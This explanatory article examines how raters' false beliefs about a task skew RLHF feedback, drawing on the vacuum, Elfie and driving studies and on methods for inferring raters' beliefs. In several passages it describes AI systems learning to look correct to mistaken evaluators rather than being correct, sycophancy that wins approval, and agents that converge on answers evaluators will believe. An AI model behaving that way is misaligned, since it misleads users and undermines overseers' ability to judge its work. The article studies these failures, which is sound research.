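# Agents Trained to Look Correct to Observers Who Misunderstand the Task

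## What does it mean for an observer to misunderstand the task?

Many robots and AI assistants learn partly from people's reactions. A person watches a robot work and judges how well it did, or reads two chatbot replies and picks the better one. Developers then adjust the machine, called the agent, so that it earns more approval. The observer is whoever reacts, whether a paid rater, a customer or a bystander. Each observer has a mental model, a set of beliefs about how the task works and what the agent can do, and these beliefs may be wrong. If they are, training favours behaviour that looks correct to the observer but may not be.

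Gong and Zhang (2020) give a household example in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* A robot vacuum cleaner can handle most floors but may get stuck on hardwood, which is too slippery for it to grip. It correctly avoids the living room, which has a hardwood floor, and cleans the rest of the house. An owner who doesn't know about the limitation sees a dirty living room and gives a low rating. An owner can also rate the robot too highly. If it gets stuck in the living room and slowly manages to clean it, an owner who thinks it is designed to clean one room at a time may give it a high rating. Both owners want clean floors, but they misjudge the robot because they are wrong about how it works.

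### How approval becomes behaviour

Some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, makes the example more exact. At each moment the vacuum is in some state (its position, which floors are clean) and takes an action (drive forward, turn). The dynamics are the rules by which actions lead to outcomes, usually in the form of probabilities: if the vacuum drives onto hardwood, it will very likely still be there a minute later. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. A trajectory is one recorded or planned sequence of states and actions, such as Tuesday's cleaning run. The reward function states numerically what the observer wants by scoring states or outcomes, and the return is the total reward of a trajectory. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement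 Learning from Human Feedback*, write the return of a trajectory τ with H steps as

R(τ) = Σ γ^h · R(s_h, a_h), summed from h = 0 to h = H − 1

where s_h and a_h are the state and action at step h, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

Ordinary reinforcement learning requires somebody to write down the reward function, which is hard for a task like "clean the house well". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead estimates the reward function from people's judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the modern version, which has three steps.

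The first is to collect comparisons. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then showed them pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors picked the better clip, called a tie, or said they could not compare the two. They took three to five seconds on an average pair and worked through hundreds or thousands of pairs per task.

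The developers then train a reward model, a neural network that predicts human approval, until its predicted choices fit the contractors' actual choices as closely as possible. Finally, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to score well on the reward model. In the 2017 system, all three processes ran at the same time, and the policy's new behaviour supplied new clips to compare. For a chatbot, people compare replies instead of clips.

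The method is attractive because people had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, while the reward model scored the rest. But a rater's error on one clip can affect the scores of thousands of similar moments that no person watched. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers train the reward model on approval and have no ground-truth measure of what is desirable.

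To get from choices to rewards, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the difference between the two returns. When the returns are equal, the observer picks A half the time. They pick A 73% of the time if its return is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

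In this form, the formula assumes the observer compares actual returns. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces these with apparent returns. The observer sees only part of each trajectory and forms a belief about what the whole trajectory might have been. The apparent return is the return they expect under that belief. Suppose run A earned 4 and run B earned 1. An observer with the full facts would choose A 95% of the time. An observer who believes A earned 2 and B earned 3 would choose A only 27% of the time. The reward model, which receives only the choices, then ranks B above A.

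Apparent return doesn't fully capture the vacuum owner's mistake, because the owner may have seen every room clearly and still be wrong about what the robot could have done instead. Gong and Zhang therefore treat a rating as a comparison between the robot's behaviour and the best behaviour the owner believes possible. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar idea into the choice formula. It replaces each return with a sum of "advantages", where an action's advantage is how much better it is than carrying on with the policy the observer imagines the agent will follow. So a false belief can distort both the observer's account of what happened and the standard they judge it by.

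### Four kinds of misunderstanding

An observer can misunderstand a task while wanting the right outcome. Casper and colleagues discuss raters with harmful opinions or malicious aims as a separate problem, and the cases below do not include them.

In the simplest case, the observer doesn't see part of what happened. Someone asks a chatbot a question, the chatbot searches the web and writes an answer, and the person clicks thumbs-up. Lang and colleagues use this example because the person never saw the web pages and so can't tell whether the answer reports them faithfully. The same thing can happen even when every page is open on the screen, because, as Casper and colleagues note, a shortage of time or attention can leave people with what is in effect a partial view.

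An observer may also see everything and still be wrong about how the world works. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, describe people who avoid a safe shortcut because they falsely believe it is dangerous. If such a person rates a delivery robot, they will mark it down each time it takes the shortcut. They know which route the robot took but are wrong about the dynamics, because they believe that route leads to accidents. Shaheen and colleagues write that standard reward-learning methods assume the observer's believed dynamics are the same as the true dynamics.

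An observer can also make a different mistake, which is to misjudge what the agent can do. Dandekar and colleagues imagine a self-driving car with two possible routes, a short one along the edge of a cliff and a longer one well away from it. A rater who believes the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the trained car drives slightly less than perfectly, that preference may send it over the edge. A rater who underrates a very good car prefers the longer road and wastes its passengers' time. The right choice depends on the car's ability after training, which a rater can hardly know while training is still going on.

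The vacuum owner also belongs in this group, although their mistake is hard to separate from a mistake about the world, since Gong and Zhang model the robot's poor grip on hardwood as part of the dynamics. The distinction is still useful because a person who understands hardwood well can know nothing about this vacuum, and teaching them more about floors would not help.

Last, the observer may not know what a correct result looks like. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which human evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model, even though they had unlimited time and nothing was hidden from them. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's view at the expense of accuracy, can earn approval for the same reason, because a user who believes a wrong answer will often mistake agreement for correctness.

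Some cases fall between not seeing and not understanding. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its camera picture and laser distance measurements to a human operator. The operator receives every data point the drone does but can't read the laser data, so the drone's software may be able to work out the size and distance of objects when the person judging it can't.

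### Why a shared mistake is not noise

Raters also make careless mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button or not paying attention. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Such errors do little harm given enough data. If clip A is far better than clip B, about 95% of answers still favour A, because half of the random answers also pick it, and the reward model still ranks A above B.

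Adding raters helps correct independent mistakes, but not a shared misunderstanding. If 1,000 raters judge independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, about 700 will be right, give or take 15, and the chance that the majority is wrong is far below one in a billion. But if 70% of people share a misconception that leads them to the wrong answer, adding raters makes a wrong verdict more likely: a single rater picked at random is right 30% of the time, a majority of three is right about 22% of the time, and a majority of 1,000 is almost never right.

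Most people in a real crowd can make the same mistake. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) found that most respondents believed the capital of Pennsylvania was Philadelphia rather than Harrisburg. Weighting votes by confidence did not correct the result, because people on both sides were about equally confident. They also asked art professionals to choose price ranges for 20th-century artworks. For a $100,000 piece, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but the panel's majority vote did so only 10% of the time. Every professional knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge repeatedly.

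Prelec and colleagues found a partial remedy. They asked each person to predict how others would vote, then picked the answer that was more popular than predicted. Over 490 questions, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. Standard RLHF comparisons don't include such predictions.

Under the choice formula, if 70% of raters wrongly prefer B to A, the reward model fits best when B's return exceeds A's by the logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. Adding raters makes the estimate of this gap more precise but no closer to the truth. Policy training then makes the error worse, because a policy trained to get the highest score will produce B every time, rather than 70% of the time, unless another part of the training prevents this.

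Independence is a strong assumption even for ordinary voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" in their work on Condorcet's jury theorem, the classical result that a large enough group of independent, mostly competent voters is almost certain to be right. In their revised theorem, large groups are fallible but still do better than small ones. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because a larger group can do better over a whole range of questions while doing worse on the particular ones where most people share a misconception. Raters can also make the same mistake without talking to each other, since they may all have read the same two-sentence task description or watched from the same camera angle. Casper and colleagues state that mistakes can be correlated across annotators, and they list common misconceptions among the things that lower the quality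 of labels. Yet most methods assume that humans are noisy but unbiased, an assumption that *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) calls wrong.

Shared mistakes are also harder to notice than random slips, which show up as disagreement between raters. A misconception that nearly everyone holds looks like consensus. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends checking feedback against a reference set with known answers, but concedes that bias is difficult to measure when human feedback is the only source of reward, which is the situation RLHF was meant for.

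Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn, every "robustly capable" agent ends up giving the answers the evaluator would believe, whether or not they are true. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because an agent can't tailor its answers to them in advance. An agent is robustly capable only if its policy is the best possible, by the measure used in training, under any change of circumstances. No real system meets this condition, so the theorem shows the direction in which training pushes agents, but not how far any given chatbot has moved.

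### Real raters and modelled observers

Everything discussed so far involves human raters, but much of the research on misunderstanding has no rater in the training loop. Instead, researchers write a mathematical model of what an observer sees, what they believe and how they respond, and a computer finds the behaviour that scores best with that model. Gong and Zhang mention robots that plan this way, using one set of dynamics for what the robot can do and another for what the human thinks it can do. Such a robot can aim to match the person's expectations.

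One can also combine the two. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modelling what human evaluators believe about an AI system's behaviour to interpret their feedback better. Gong and Zhang's method estimates the owner's beliefs and wishes together from the ratings.

Evidence from actual raters and evidence from modelled observers have different weaknesses. Ratings reflect the confusions people really have, including ones no researcher thought of, but a low score doesn't show its cause. The vacuum's owner might dislike the noise, for example. With a modelled observer, researchers know the cause exactly because they specified it, and they can prove what behaviour follows. How well the proof applies to real people depends on how closely they resemble the model. Lang and colleagues admit that people don't behave like their observer,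 who chooses by the logistic formula. They defend the model as an optimistic simplification and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

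## Do people's mistaken beliefs change the feedback they give?

The vacuum owner is an invented example. Testing whether beliefs shape feedback requires changing what people believe without changing what they want. Shaheen and colleagues did this by changing people's beliefs about the ground an agent would walk on, and Dandekar and colleagues did it by changing their beliefs about a self-driving car's abilities. In both experiments, feedback changed with people's beliefs, though the evidence from the first is stronger.

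### Stable ground and slippery ground

Shaheen and colleagues asked 211 people to help a cartoon elf called Elfie plan a walk to a cookie. Each map was a 6-by-12 grid of tiles with 12 to 25 holes. The games covered only planning, so participants never saw Elfie walk, slip or reach the cookie.

Everyone had the same goal of reaching the cookie without falling, and only the ground differed. The researchers randomly assigned each person maps of either dry grass or ice and snow, and later showed them one of two randomly chosen messages. One message described the tiles as stable and the cliff edges as completely safe. The other warned that the ground was extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Both messages described how the ground behaves and left the choice of route open, because telling people to take the long way round would only have tested whether they obeyed.

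The best route depends on whether the ground is slippery. To generate routes, the researchers set a penalty of 1 for each step, a reward of 10 for the cookie and a penalty of 100 for a fall. In the slippery version, stepping on a tile next to a hole carried a one-in-three chance of slipping towards the hole. Each such step therefore has an expected penalty of about 33, which is much larger than the penalty for a detour of several steps, while on stable ground the detour has no benefit.

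People then gave three types of feedback in random order, with five maps for each type. In the comparison game, they chose between a route suited to stable ground and a route suited to slippery ground. In the correction game, they dragged points on a proposed route to change it. In the "off" game, modelled on an off switch, they placed up to five obstacles. Each obstacle stopped Elfie's plan where it was placed and forced a new plan from there. The researchers scored all three games by how closely a person's routes resembled the slippery-ground routes rather than the stable-ground ones.

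The researchers also measured people's beliefs, because a difference in feedback between the two messages could have had another cause. People might have taken the message as a hint about what the researchers wanted. Between the message and the games, each person looked at a plan that ran along the cliff edge and rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip.

A mediation analysis then splits the message's effect on feedback into an indirect effect, which passes through belief, and a direct effect, which is the rest. To get the indirect effect, the analysis estimates how much the message changed the slip rating and how much feedback varied with the slip rating among people who had read the same message, then multiplies the two. The results below are in standard deviations, and a negative effect means that the "stable" message moved feedback towards routes along the edge.

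| Setting | Message → belief | Belief → feedback | Indirect effect (95% interval) | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | −1.326 | 0.448 | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.475 |
| Ice | −0.918 | 0.356 | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) | −0.662 |

Neither interval for the indirect effect includes zero, so in both settings people who thought a slip was less likely gave feedback that favoured the edge. The effect looks larger on grass, but the interval for the difference between the settings runs from −0.641 to 0.102, so there may be no difference.

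The direct effects are also large, since the measured belief accounts for only a little over half of the message's total effect on grass and about a third on ice. Some of the remainder may be compliance by people who did take the message as a hint. Some may also be belief that the rating missed, because a single five-point rating of one plan is a crude measure of what someone believes. The study's design can't separate these two explanations.

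Another weakness is that the researchers randomised the message but only measured the belief. A nervous person might both expect slips and like long routes for unrelated reasons. To reduce this problem, the researchers had people rate slips and draw their own route before the message, and adjusted for both. The evidence that the message changed feedback is secure, but the evidence that it did so by changing beliefs is somewhat weaker.

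The type of feedback made no detectable difference. Tests for a difference between the games gave p-values of at least 0.428 on grass and 0.120 on ice, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Shaheen and colleagues conclude that switching from comparisons to corrections would not remove the problem. A study of this size could miss modest differences between the games, but the message's total effect was about one standard deviation, so the tests would probably have shown a difference if the message had no effect in one game.

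The participants in this experiment were not strictly mistaken, because the ground had no properties beyond those in the pictures and messages. The experiment shows that people's feedback depends on what they believe about the ground, and this does harm when those beliefs are wrong. If someone read the danger message and then judged an agent on stable ground, a learner that took their feedback at face value would infer that they like long routes for their own sake.

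The sample was also narrow. About 97% of participants had ties to Arizona State University, and their average age was 20. The messages were extreme, describing edges as either "completely safe" or dangerous, and Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge that real misconceptions may be subtler. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence of how much an ordinary misconception would change an ordinary rater's feedback.

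### Should comparisons be immune?

Comparisons, a common type of feedback, should arguably avoid this problem. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) contrasts them with demonstrations, in which a person steers the agent themselves. Steering requires planning, so someone who is wrong about the dynamics will steer badly. But when a person compares two trajectories that have already taken place, the paper argues, the dynamics "play no role". It models the choice with the Bradley-Terry formula, plus a number for how reliably the person picks the trajectory with the higher return. The formula doesn't include what might have happened, so a false belief about ice can't change the choice it predicts. If this is right, a robot that knew its owner misjudged ice could ask for comparisons instead of demonstrations.

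Ghosal and colleagues ran a study with seven people. The participants made close to the best possible choices when comparing trajectories but did worse when giving demonstrations, partly because the researchers had deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery. This fits the argument but doesn't test it, because the researchers didn't give any participants a false belief about the trajectories they compared.

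The argument and the Elfie experiment can both be right, because Elfie's advisers compared plans whose outcomes they never saw. Suppose the direct route takes 11 steps, three of them beside holes, and a detour takes 17. If Elfie has walked both routes and reached the cookie each time, the direct route earned −11 + 10 = −1 and the detour earned −17 + 10 = −7. Anyone who adds up the rewards will prefer the direct route, whatever they believe about the ice.

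If neither route has been carried out yet, the person has to predict the outcomes from their own beliefs. Someone who believes the danger message expects a one-in-three chance of slipping on each dangerous tile, which gives Elfie about a 30% chance of getting past all three. By that estimate, the direct route has an expected return below −70, much worse than the detour's.

This narrows the immunity, because raters often see something between a bare plan and a finished task. Christiano and colleagues' clips lasted one or two seconds. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give an example in which a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows a single step to the left, away from the treasure, and another shows two steps towards it. Each step has a reward of −1, so the single step has the higher summed reward, −1 against −2. Most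 people would still prefer the clip that makes progress. But someone who believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, would see the step to the left as a shortcut.

Marklund and Van Roy capture this by adding a term for the future:

score of a clip = sum of rewards in the clip + V(final state)

V is what the observer expects the agent to earn from the final state onwards. It depends on what the observer believes about the dynamics, so two people who want the same thing can score the same clip differently. Some evidence suggests that real raters look ahead in this way. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the reward models in Christiano and colleagues' experiments gave credit for rewards the agent was about to earn.

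Mistaken beliefs may affect feedback even on a finished trajectory, because people may not judge it by adding up its rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared summed reward with regret, which measures how far each of the agent's decisions fell short of the best one available. Regret fitted human preferences better. To judge by regret, an observer needs some idea of the best decision, which depends on their believed dynamics. An observer who thinks the edge is deadly and watches Elfie walk along it to the cookie may think Elfie was reckless and got lucky. They could prefer the detour even after seeing both routes end well.

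People don't seem firmly attached to either way of judging. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught everyone the same reward function for a delivery game and then asked which of two paths showed better behaviour. Some people saw each path's summed reward beside it, some saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use these numbers, but people's choices moved towards the path favoured by whichever number they saw. Changing the wording of the question also shifted choices, though less consistently.

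How much false beliefs affect a comparison therefore depends partly on the interface. Mistaken ideas about what could have happened affect people less when they judge by summed reward than when they judge by regret. But developers can rarely display the right numbers, because they use RLHF when they don't have the reward function needed to calculate them.

### What people think the agent can do

Elfie's advisers held different beliefs about the world. Dandekar and colleagues study beliefs about the agent. Their choice formula adds up advantages, and each advantage is the difference between two expected returns:

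advantage(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the return the observer expects if the agent starts in state s and behaves as they imagine it will. Q(s, a) is the return they expect if it first takes action a and then behaves that way. Adding up the advantages, Q(s, a) − V(s), amounts to judging by regret if the observer imagines a perfect agent. If they imagine a clumsy one, a step towards a cliff scores badly because they expect the next step to be worse.

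Ideally, raters would picture the agent as it will be after training, as in the example of the cliff road. Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on what a wrong picture can cost. The trained policy falls short of the best one available by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where δ measures the mismatch between the rater's beliefs and the ideal ones, and γ is the discount that makes later rewards count for less. The expression has the form of a running total. If a false belief costs at most δ at each step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, then the total is at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which equals δ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, the limit is ten times δ, and with γ at 0.99 it is a hundred times δ. So a small misjudgement can matter a great deal in a long task. The bound is only a ceiling, though, and the actual loss may be far smaller or even zero.

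A rater's false belief about an agent does harm only when it changes which option the rater prefers. Suppose an agent makes a fraction ε of its moves at random. A route along a cliff saves six steps, worth one point each, but includes three tiles where one random move in four leads to a fall that loses 100 points. The expected loss from falling is about 3 × ε/4 × 100, or 75ε, so the cliff route is better only if ε is below 0.08. A rater who believes the agent is perfect will prefer the cliff route. That preference is still correct if ε is 0.05, but if ε is 0.3, the cliff route loses about 16.5 more points per trip than the safe one.

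In a simulated grid world, Dandekar and colleagues paired agents of different abilities with simulated raters who held different beliefs about those abilities. In general, training worked best when the rater's belief matched the agent's actual ability, and assuming a perfect agent was often a mistake. At ε = 0.1, however, a different belief worked better than the matching one.

These raters were simulated, so they followed the formula by construction. To test whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues ran a study with driving clips. They primed one group to think of the self-driving car as safe and another to think of it as unsafe, and gave a control group neither message, with 46 people in each group. The preferences of the two primed groups differed (p = 0.015), meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 1.5% of the time if the priming had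 no effect. The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. Ignoring ties, this means a random person from the higher-scoring primed group would score higher than a random person from the other primed group about 65% of the time.

The clips showed completed, legal driving, so the car's reputation should have made no difference if people had judged only what happened on screen. The effect of reputation is the best evidence that Ghosal and colleagues' argument can fail for real raters even when they watch completed behaviour. However, each clip showed only part of a journey, so viewers could still imagine what came next.

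But this is only one modest result. Neither primed group differed significantly from the control group, so the study can't show whether the reassuring message, the alarming one or both together produced the gap. The researchers also left out many of the 259 people they recruited and analyzed only the answers people were very confident about. Priming might affect how confident people feel, in which case the remaining answers could differ between the groups for reasons other than a change in preference.

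Both experiments planted beliefs in participants, so they don't show how often people hold false beliefs on their own. Misconceptions about robots may be quite common. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) asked viewers of genuine robot videos about the robots' capabilities. Viewers in the control group were right 46.1% of the time on a two-option question about the environments a robot could handle, and 27.9% of the time on a three-option question about the tasks it could do. Guessing would have scored 50% and about 33%, so something in the videos must have led many viewers to the same wrong answers. The study measured what viewers believed but not how they would rate a robot, so the evidence that such misconceptions affect feedback still comes from the two experiments with planted beliefs.

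### How much lies behind a stated preference?

So far, we have treated a preference as something a person works out from what they want and believe, but sometimes people may do much less reasoning than that. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 online workers compare pairs of chatbot replies. On 4 of the 20 pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, presented it as their choice and asked why they had picked it. In 91% of these 200 swaps, the worker raised no objection. One worker had chosen a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. When shown a reply that said Lucifer was a planet, the worker praised it for being "specific and accurate".

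Psychologists call this choice blindness, but it was less complete than the 91% figure suggests. Only 21% of the explanations drew on the swapped reply. Another 34.5% matched the reply the person had originally chosen, which suggests that some memory of the real reason survived, and 35.5% were too vague to trace to either. The page also showed only one reply, so people had nothing to compare it with. Most importantly for RLHF, a reward model learns from the click, and the swap came after it. The experiment shows that people often can't defend or even recognise their choices, not that the choices were wrong.

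*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on survey research into "non-attitudes", answers that people give on the spot without having an opinion and may not repeat if asked again. According to the paper, many RLHF judgements probably rest on stable preferences, especially when one reply is clearly better, and the risk of collecting non-attitudes is mainly in open-ended or value-laden questions.

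Developers can look for non-attitudes by asking the same question twice. This check would miss a firm misconception, because a rater who is sure the cliff edge is deadly will mark down the safe shortcut both times.

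## What does a learner conclude from mistaken feedback, and can it correct for the mistake?

What a learner concludes from consistently mistaken feedback depends on what it assumes the rater knows. The usual assumption is that the rater understands the environment's dynamics correctly. Under that assumption, the learner can mistake the rater's false belief about the dynamics for something the rater wants.

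### Two paths to the same goal

Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for each step, 10 for reaching the goal and −100 for falling, without discounting. A short path has 6 steps, and the second to fifth run beside a cliff. A long path has 12 steps, none of them near the cliff. The ground is firm, so the agent never falls. The short path has a return of −6 + 10 = 4, and the long path has a return of −12 + 10 = −2.

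The user, however, believes the ground is icy and that the robot has a one-third chance of falling at each edge tile, which would end the trip. By their estimate, the robot has a (2/3)⁴ chance, about 20%, of getting past all four edge tiles, and the short path has an expected return of about −82. They expect the long path to return 80 points more, so under the Bradley-Terry formula they choose it practically every time.

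The learner correctly models the ground as firm and assumes the user does too. Falls don't happen on firm ground, so the penalty for falling can't explain why the user chose the long path. The only other differences are that the long path has six more steps and the short path has four edge tiles. If the learner keeps the step penalty at 1, it has to conclude that the user dislikes the edge tiles themselves, by more than 1.5 points each. If the user scored each path with the return they expected, the learner could match both scores with a penalty of about 21.5 per edge tile, since 4 − 4 × 21.5 = −82.

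This reward function fits the feedback perfectly, but it includes a dislike the user doesn't have. On firm ground, the robot takes the long path and loses 6 points on every trip. It also makes the same mistake in new situations. If someone puts a fence along the cliff, the user will be happy with the short path, but the robot will still take the long one, because it has learned to avoid edges rather than falls. It would walk up to 86 extra steps to avoid four edge tiles. If the short path were the only one, the robot would stay at home, because a return of 0 is higher than −82.

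The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the ground is icy but the user thinks it is firm, so they prefer the short path. A learner that knows about the ice and assumes the user does too would conclude that the user knowingly accepts an 80% chance of a fall to save a few steps. With the other rewards unchanged, the short path is better only if the penalty for a fall is less than about 0.46 points, half the penalty for a single step. A robot that learned this would treat falls as trivial everywhere.

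To avoid both errors, a learner needs to interpret the feedback using the dynamics the user believes in, then plan using the real ones. Once it knows that the user believes there is ice, the true reward function already predicts their preference for the long path, so the learner has no reason to infer that the user dislikes edges. It can then plan for ground without ice and take the short path. But the learner usually doesn't know what the user believes, and may have to infer it from the same feedback.

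### Inferring beliefs and wishes from ratings

Gong and Zhang try to jointly estimate a person's reward function and the person's beliefs about what a robot's actions do. The robot performs randomly generated behaviours and the person rates each one. The method treats the reward of a state as a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the robot is wet. The unknowns are the weights and the probabilities the person assigns to the outcomes of each action.

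To connect these unknowns to a rating, the method turns the person's ideal of how the robot should behave, which depends on both, into a policy π. This imagined policy is "softmax", meaning that it usually picks the better actions but sometimes picks worse ones. The person then rates the robot's n actions by how well they match the imagined policy:

expected rating = highest rating × (π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ))^(1/n)

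Suppose the person would expect a robot's first two actions with probability 0.9 each and its third with probability 0.1. The product is 0.081 and its cube root is about 0.43, which gives an expected rating of about 2.2 on a scale up to 5. One surprising action can therefore greatly lower a robot's rating, even if the action was sensible.

The method starts with prior assumptions about the weights and beliefs. It then adjusts its estimates of both to make the observed ratings likely while keeping them fairly close to those assumptions.

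Gong and Zhang first tested their method on simulated users of a 7-by-7 grid with a reward of 5 in one corner and a penalty of 5 in another. Some users believed that the "up" and "down" actions were swapped, and others were wrong about all four directions. Gong and Zhang compared the method with a version that assumed correct beliefs and with two existing techniques. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL) infers a reward function from actions and also assumed correct beliefs here. They adapted the other technique, Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics (SERD), to ratings. The table gives the distance between the learned and true rewards, so lower is better.

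| Method | Error, up and down swapped | Error, all directions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's method | 12.17 | 12.61 |
| SERD, adapted | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, beliefs assumed correct | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| MaxEnt IRL, beliefs assumed correct | 23.32 | 28.02 |

With up and down swapped, the two methods that assumed the user's beliefs were correct learned roughly the opposite of what the user wanted. If a user wants the robot at the top of the grid but thinks "down" will take it there, they approve when it chooses "down". A learner that assumes the user understands the controls then infers that the user wants the robot at the bottom. Gong and Zhang's method roughly halved the error. This was a favourable test, because the simulated users had the kind of belief and reward function that the method assumes.

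The researchers then tested the method with real people, using a robot that fetches coffee from a café. In the rain, the robot can carry an umbrella to stay dry, but it may then spill the coffee. One group rated a humanoid robot and another rated a non-humanoid mobile robot, and both saw the same seven demonstrations. The researchers set the true dynamics so that the humanoid was less likely to spill coffee while holding an umbrella.

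Before the demonstrations, people answered two questions on a five-point scale. They thought the humanoid was more likely to spill than the mobile robot (3.58 against 2.92 on average), when in fact the mobile robot was more likely to. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). Gong and Zhang's method inferred both the mistaken belief and the preference from the ratings alone. The version that interpreted the ratings using the true spill probabilities, rather than people's beliefs, wrongly inferred that people cared more about the mobile robot getting wet.

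This result is encouraging, but the study was small. Gong and Zhang recruited 20 people per condition and kept 12 valid responses in each, after removing people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. The p-values for the differences in the two answers were 0.047 and 0.027, so neither difference is very secure. The robot's appearance also seems to have changed both what people believed and what they wanted, whereas the Elfie experiment gave everyone the same goal. The method put two group averages in the right order, but the study doesn't show that it could infer one person's false belief accurately enough to plan a robot's behaviour around it.

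### Learning beliefs from how people steer

Another approach is to learn a person's beliefs separately, on tasks where their goal is already known. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) did this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, using people's actions instead of their ratings. They reason that an action that looks clumsy may be sensible given the person's mistaken beliefs about how their actions affect the environment. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road may have steered well for a dry one.

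The method assumes that people choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

Q(s, a) = the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)

Here s′ is the next state and V is the value of continuing from it. The expectation uses the person's believed dynamics, not the real ones. Since the researchers know the reward R on the training tasks, they can search for the believed dynamics that make the person's actions most likely. They have to infer these beliefs because a recording shows only what each key press actually did.

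One training task is not enough to infer what a player believes about the controls. If the player only ever tries to reach one flag, their actions are consistent with believing that every key leads to that flag. Using several flags in different places rules this out, because the same beliefs have to explain all the player's attempts. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the player's beliefs are similar to the real dynamics. This helped when the error was the same everywhere, such as left always meaning down, but had mixed effects when the error varied from place to place.

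The researchers tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a task with a known goal. Players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and under the method, their actions fit a slower version of the game better. The researchers trained the model for each player on data from earlier players. When they checked it against that player's own data, they got the same model, so the players seem to have misjudged the game in much the same way.

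The researchers then used the model to help players land. When a player pressed a key, the system inferred where the player expected the lander to go and fired the thruster that would bring it closest to that point. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

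Nobody can check the inferred beliefs directly, so the researchers take the players' improvement as evidence that the inferences were accurate. But the assistance also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, and a slower lander might be easier to land whatever the player believes about gravity. The study also tested only whether the model could help people act. For reward learning, the most important step is using inferred beliefs to recover an unknown reward function, but the researchers tested this only on simulated users of a small grid with scrambled controls. The method worked well there, whereas standard methods failed and a version of SERD that estimated rewards and beliefs together did much worse.

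These results depend on the learner knowing the real dynamics and what the person wants on the training tasks, and on the person acting nearly as well as possible given their beliefs. In the tasks with continuous movement, the model of those beliefs had at most seven adjustable numbers. The results also depend on the person's beliefs staying the same throughout. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) criticises this assumption, which it finds in several earlier methods, including this one. Someone who has just bought a robot vacuum, for example, may have quite different beliefs about it a month later.

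### Separating goals from beliefs in comparisons

Marklund and Van Roy aim to recover what a person wants without finding out exactly what that person believes. Their formula scores a clip by adding the rewards in it to the expected future value, V. The learner uses this formula to estimate the rewards and V together from the person's choices. False beliefs about what happens next affect V, so they needn't distort the estimated rewards.

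A learner that leaves out V, the value the person places on the state where a clip ends, will mistake differences in V for differences in reward. Suppose action A earns 0 and ends in a state the person values at 1, while action B earns 0.5 and ends in a state they value at −1. The person prefers the clip of A, 1 to −0.5. If the learner sees this pair often enough and counts only the rewards inside the clips, it will conclude that A earns more than B. This can happen even if the person's beliefs are accurate.

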